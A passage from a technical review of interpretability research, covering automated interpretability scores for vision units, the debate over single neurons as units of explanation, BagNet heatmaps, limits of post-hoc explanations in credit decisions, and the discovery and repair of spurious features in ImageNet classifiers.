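for each of the two test photos. Suppose the correct photo has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the other photo has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.3 for the correct photo and −0.1 for the other, and the program favours the correct one. It turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly,

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where q⁺ is the correct photo and q⁻ the other. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and the constant α sets how quickly p moves away from 0.5. The researchers chose α to match human scores on 5 per cent of the units. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photos.

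The score is a very good substitute for human participants. Across the units from the 2023 study, its correlation with human accuracy was 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because about 30 people had judged each unit, which leaves some noise in the human scores. They also used the score to predict results in advance. From each of two models, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that had not yet been tested on people, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones.

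With this score the researchers could examine more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable model. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the differences came from their lowest-scoring units. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This was less encouraging than the result in 2023, when accuracy had seemed not to matter for natural exemplars.

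A similar pattern appeared while a single network, a ResNet-50, was learning. Its average score rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training images and then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

They also compared the original units of a layer with the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference. Pach and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoder features did far better than original units on their Monosemanticity Score. One likely reason is that a mixed unit can still do well in the two-photo task. If a unit responds to phones and rulers, its strong references will include both, so a test photo of a phone will resemble some of them. The unit's Monosemanticity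 Score would be low, because phones don't look like rulers.

### Guessing by elimination

The two-photo task has another weakness, which affects comparisons between models. A participant who doesn't know what activates a unit can still rule out the test photo that resembles the weak references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this helps. They replaced the strong references with photos from the exact middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Without help from the weak references, accuracy should then have been 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer type of network that processes an image as a series of patches).

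In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is more than 26 above its own, so subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking. Subtraction may not be quite the right correction, since people may rely less on elimination when the strong references are informative. But a gap of three points isn't enough to establish which of two models is easier to understand. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same problem, because its formula includes s(q, E⁻), which can favour the right photo even if the strong references are useless. Its ranking of 835 models, most of which differ very little, therefore needs some caution.

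The criticism affects the other results much less. Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without any weak references, and natural exemplars did better there too, by 73 to 64 per cent with a single reference image. The task with the covered photos never used weak references. In the 2023 study, most of the differences between models were too small to be statistically significant, so swapping two of them does not show that scale helps.

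Colin and colleagues designed a test that participants cannot solve by elimination. Participants study images that activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active, and then click where they expect it to be active in a new photo. In a second test, they describe the feature in words. The researchers applied both tests to six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. An ordinary transformer trained on labelled photos scored 86 in the clicking test, on a scale where 50 is chance. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80.

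Scores in neither test correlated significantly with how well the models classify images, segment them into regions or group the parts of an object. But with only six models, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, so the results are compatible with the decline that Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2024. Scores were higher for features whose activity was concentrated in a small region of the image. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their scores, as they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score in the clicking test.

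### Are single units the right thing to study?

Colin and colleagues used autoencoder features because they consider single units too mixed for a fair comparison. The Tübingen experiments, by contrast, assume that it makes sense to explain single units. Zimmermann and colleagues state this assumption in the 2023 paper. They argue that single units must carry some meaning because people do better than chance, but they accept that a network could also encode features across many units.

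At that time many researchers had given up on interpreting single units, at least in language models. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and many groups turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026 opinion began to shift back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons form as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's.

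The debate widened in October 2026, when Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for hopelessly mixed neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Counted this way, roughly 90 per cent of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

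Part of the essay is about InceptionV1, the network used in the first Tübingen experiments. Cammarata had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, and versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly legible. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that size alone makes little difference. It fits less well with GoogLeNet's first place among 835 models, since GoogLeNet is the original InceptionV1, without the improvements. This may be because choosing between two extreme photos is far easier than saying what a unit does. Running the two-photo task on the improved network, with less extreme photos, would help test Cammarata's claim.

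Some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, provided more systematic evidence. It found that neurons are sparsely active and that short descriptions can predict when they fire.

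Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The Tübingen experiments could not have detected a shared effect like this, since they measure only which images activate a unit, not how the unit affects the network's answer. A vision unit that looks mixed in its natural exemplars might likewise have a single effect, although evidence from language models can't settle that.

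Even if every unit were clear, a whole prediction would still be hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, reports how many neurons 23 open language models must keep active for each token (a word or part of a word) for their predictions to stay almost as good. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

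## Explaining single decisions with heatmaps, attribution scores and concepts

A prediction is hard to explain when it depends on thousands of units that influence one another. One solution is to build a network that adds up its evidence. Brendel and Bethge did this for images in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), so their heatmaps show exactly how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. For models without this structure, von Luxburg's group has proved that a reader may learn almost nothing new about the model from a single explanation. Hein's group has nevertheless used explanations to find faults in image classifiers.

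### A network that adds up patches

Brendel and Bethge's networks, called BagNets, score every small square patch of a photo separately. The score of the whole photo for a class c, such as "cardinal", is the average over all P patches:

score(c) = (1/P) Σ e(c, p)

where e(c, p) is the evidence for class c in patch p. The heatmap is a map of these values. Nobody has to estimate how much the patch with the beak mattered, because its contribution is one term of the sum. The arrangement of the patches doesn't count, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photo of a bicycle.

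The heatmap is therefore faithful by construction about where the evidence is, but it doesn't show why a patch got its score, because a BagNet still processes each patch with a deep network, a variant of ResNet-50. The patches are small enough for people to guess the reason, at 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side in photos of 224 by 224 pixels. When Brendel and Bethge collected the highest-scoring patches for "tench", a large fish, many showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera.

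With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet's five best guesses included the right label for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photos, compared with 90.1 per cent for VGG-16, a popular conventional network of the time. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. BagNets process about 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less as it passes through their layers.

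Brendel and Bethge then checked whether ordinary networks rely on the same patches. They covered the 100 small squares that a heatmap ranked highest and measured how much probability the network still gave to its original label. For ResNet-50, 0.26 remained when the heatmaps came from the 17-pixel BagNet, compared with 0.38 for the best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself. The BagNet heatmaps thus located the important regions better than methods with full access to ResNet-50, although covering parts of a photo is an imperfect test.

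A BagNet heatmap can't be taken as an exact explanation of ResNet-50. If a network simply adds up evidence from different parts of a photo, covering several distant parts at once should have the same effect as the sum of the effects of covering each one separately. That was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

### How much can one explanation reveal?

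Most models in use don't add up their evidence in this simple way, so people who want an explanation have to rely on post-hoc methods. Günther and colleagues ask what a person learns about the model from such an explanation, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. They work mainly with tabular data, such as loan applications, though the mathematics also applies to images.

Suppose a bank's model f gives an applicant x₀ a score. The applicant knows only that f belongs to some set of functions F, for instance all decision trees of a certain size. Learning the score rules out every function that would have given a different one, and leaves the set F_predict. Learning the explanation E(f, x₀) as well leaves F_explain, the functions that agree on both. The explanation is informative if

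R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

where R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. To compute it, draw some random applicants, toss a coin for each to get a label of +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average quality of the match, over many draws, is the complexity. A set that can match any sequence of coin tosses has the highest possible value, and a set with only one function has a complexity of zero.

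An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A gradient explanation, for example, gives the slope of f at x₀. The functions x and x + 10x² both have the value 0 and the slope 1 at x = 0, but at x = 0.5 the first equals 0.5 and the second 3.0. If f can be any differentiable function, its slope at one point doesn't limit its values even a short distance away. The remaining functions can fit random labels as well as before, so the explanation is not informative. But if the second derivative is never larger than 0.2 in size, the value at 0.5 must lie within 0.025 of 0.5, and the recipient learns a good deal from the slope.

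Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for four common types of explanation:

| Explanation | What the applicant receives | Not informative if f could be | Informative if f must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes with each column | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slopes that change slowly |
| SHAP | Each column's share of the score, based on averages over other applicants | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
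| Anchor | A rule, such as "income below 20,000", and the share of matching applicants with the same decision | A decision tree of any depth, unless the rule has no exceptions | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | A changed application that would get a different decision | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across much of the data, not just near x₀. The result holds because SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its output for points that share at least one column value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit random labels everywhere else and still produce the required values.

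This result holds even for additive models, which compute a separate term for each column and add the terms up. SHAP recovers each column's term exactly, minus that term's average. An applicant would learn exactly how much income counted in their own case, and many applicants would be satisfied with that. But if each term can be a tree of any depth, the explanation is uninformative under the definition. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods can't sensibly be judged one decision at a time, because they evaluate the model at other points too. That is a reasonable way to judge a method, but most applicants have a different standard in mind.

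The definition is also lenient in that it counts any reduction in complexity, however small. If the second derivative in the example could be as large as 20, the value at 0.5 could lie anywhere between −2 and 3, and the gradient would still count as informative. The theorems don't establish how much information is enough to be useful. The paper's later title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, suits these results better than the original claim that informative explanations "only exist for simple functions".

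The bank can make an explanation informative by disclosing something about the model, such as a limit on the depth of its trees, or by making the explanation cover a whole region. An anchor without exceptions covers a region, and so does a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest one, because every application closer to x₀ must get the same decision as x₀. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. A gradient can also be guaranteed to change little within a stated distance of x₀, which is informative if the model's slopes are limited. The University of Tübingen's *Theoretical guarantees for explainable machine learning* describes a project, running from October 2025 to September 2028, meant to establish which assumptions attribution methods need.

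### When the bank writes the explanation

All these remedies require the applicant to believe the bank. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the applicant has little reason to, because the bank wants nobody to be able to contest its decision, which the applicant may want to do. Von Luxburg is a coauthor, and Finck is a legal scholar.

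A bank explaining a decision can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. For the same person and the same model, one version of SHAP gave a high score to the first of 12 columns, while another method, DiCE, ranked the ninth column highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 columns, every individual had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. The bank can also influence the explanation by choosing the model. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made the same prediction 94 per cent of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.

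SHAP also needs a reference group for comparison. In a constructed example with two groups of applicants, switching the reference from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all of the importance from one column to the other. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels, so a customer who received either would have no way of noticing a problem.

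Bordt, Finck and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can prove that the bank gave the wrong reason. They expect that much of this criticism does not apply to models that are interpretable by design, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in a dispute.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether applicants could pool their explanations and check them against one another. In its setup, an auditor sees only a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor can test the rule on other applicants in the same region. For example, if the rule predicts refusal for everyone in the region but the model accepted a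 third of them, the explanation was poor.

This works only if enough applicants share a region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of all applicants, the number of applicants the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. In the worst case no auditor can succeed with far fewer, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that succeeds with about that many.

The regions can be extremely small. In one constructed dataset, the points lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the label changes from each sphere to the next. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 columns, that is less than one applicant in a billion. The regions may be larger in real data, and the researchers think that anchors can be audited when a table has few columns.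 The framework doesn't cover SHAP explanations, because they don't come with a region or a rule.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore want auditors to have more access to the model. But an auditor with such access hardly needs the bank's explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can test it directly for discrimination on data they choose.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues found no general duty to explain in the draft of the EU's AI Act. Article 86 of the final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems and significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't prescribe a technical method. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods could be appropriate under the Act without further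 information. They are computer scientists and acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still disputed.

### Explanations for developers

A developer who wants to find faults in their own model has no reason to want a misleading explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful here because they can identify some of the factors behind a decision. Günther and colleagues object that their theorems apply to honest explanations too. They are right, but a developer has much more than one prediction and one explanation to work with, and can treat an explanation as a guess about the model, test it on new inputs, and discard it if it fails.

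A developer can also train the model differently so that its explanations become easier to read. On images, the raw gradient often looks like noise. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay, Akata and von Luxburg, 2022) offers a reason. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Some small changes to an image produce another realistic image, such as one with a slightly thicker pen stroke, but most produce speckle. Under this hypothesis, an attribution makes sense to people to the extent that it points toward changes that keep the image realistic.

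To measure this, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and used it to find the realistic directions at each image. They then computed what fraction of an attribution's length lies in those directions. For handwritten digits with 1,024 pixels and 10 realistic directions, a random attribution would score about 0.1. Gradients scored above the random baseline on all six datasets. Three refinements of the gradient scored higher, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. In a user study, participants found the realistic part of an attribution more structured than the rest.

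This is evidence about how plausible the explanations look, not how faithful they are to the network's decision. The researchers note that the realistic part always looks structured, even if it has nothing to do with the decision. More practically, they found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, brought the gradients closer to the realistic directions on every dataset.

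### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

Hein's group used a network trained in this way to search for faults in image classifiers. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for spurious features, which often appear alongside an object without being part of it. They call such a feature harmful if it can trigger the label when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's training photos of hummingbirds, and several classifiers label photos of feeders without birds "hummingbird". Ordinary test scores don't reveal the fault, because the test photos of hummingbirds contain feeders too.

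Their method splits up a class's score, as a BagNet does, but by pattern instead of by place. In the last layer of the network, a ResNet-50, the score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of the activations of 2,048 units. The researchers record the 2,048 weighted activations for every training photo of a hummingbird. They then use principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the combinations of units which vary most from photo to photo. This lets them rewrite the score exactly as

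f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component. One component for "hummingbird" responds to feeders.

To label the components, a machine learning researcher looked at ten for each of the 1,000 classes. For each component, the researcher saw the five training photos with the largest contribution, a feature visualization that started from a plain grey image, and heatmaps for all six images. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the visualization and photos mainly showed something other than the object and the heatmaps mostly missed the object. This took about 45 seconds a class, or 13 hours in all. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 harmful features in 233 classes. The second person didn't look for components that the first had missed, so there may well be more harmful features.

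The components seem to have been a better choice than single units. In a comparison on another network, the five most important units for "hummingbird" all responded to much the same photos and none picked up the feeder, while the components separated different kinds of photos.

The Bethge and Brendel labs had found that feature visualizations are weak evidence on their own, but Neuhaus and colleagues checked their findings on real photos. They searched a collection of nine million images for ones that showed the spurious feature without the object. The adversarially trained classifier labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". It also labelled some photos of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of ImageNet's labels too. These mistakes are far stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the model failed in the way one would expect from the explanation.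 Three ordinary classifiers made the same mistakes, so the fault lies mostly in the training photos.

The researchers picked 100 of the features and collected 75 such photos for each in a new dataset, Spurious ImageNet. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives the object's label a higher probability on a photo of the object than on a photo with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The adversarially trained network scored 0.63. The researchers had kept only photos that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the dataset is useful for comparing models but not for measuring how often they fail on everyday photos.

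The fix, called SpuFix, needs no retraining. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution whenever that contribution would raise the score of its class. This lifted the adversarially trained network from 0.63 to 0.76, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. The researchers see this small loss as partly a good sign, because the network had been right about some images for the wrong reason. Some test photos labelled "puck", for instance, don't show the puck after cropping.

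To repair other classifiers, the program finds the direction in each one that varies most closely with the spurious component across the training photos. This produced much smaller gains. The score of ConvNeXt-L, a modern network with an accuracy of 84.8 per cent, rose only from 0.80 to 0.82, with no loss of accuracy. Broader training data helped ConvNeXt-L considerably more. A version first trained on a larger set of photos, in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own labels, scored 0.91 without the fix, although models trained this way still made many mistakes on some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop".
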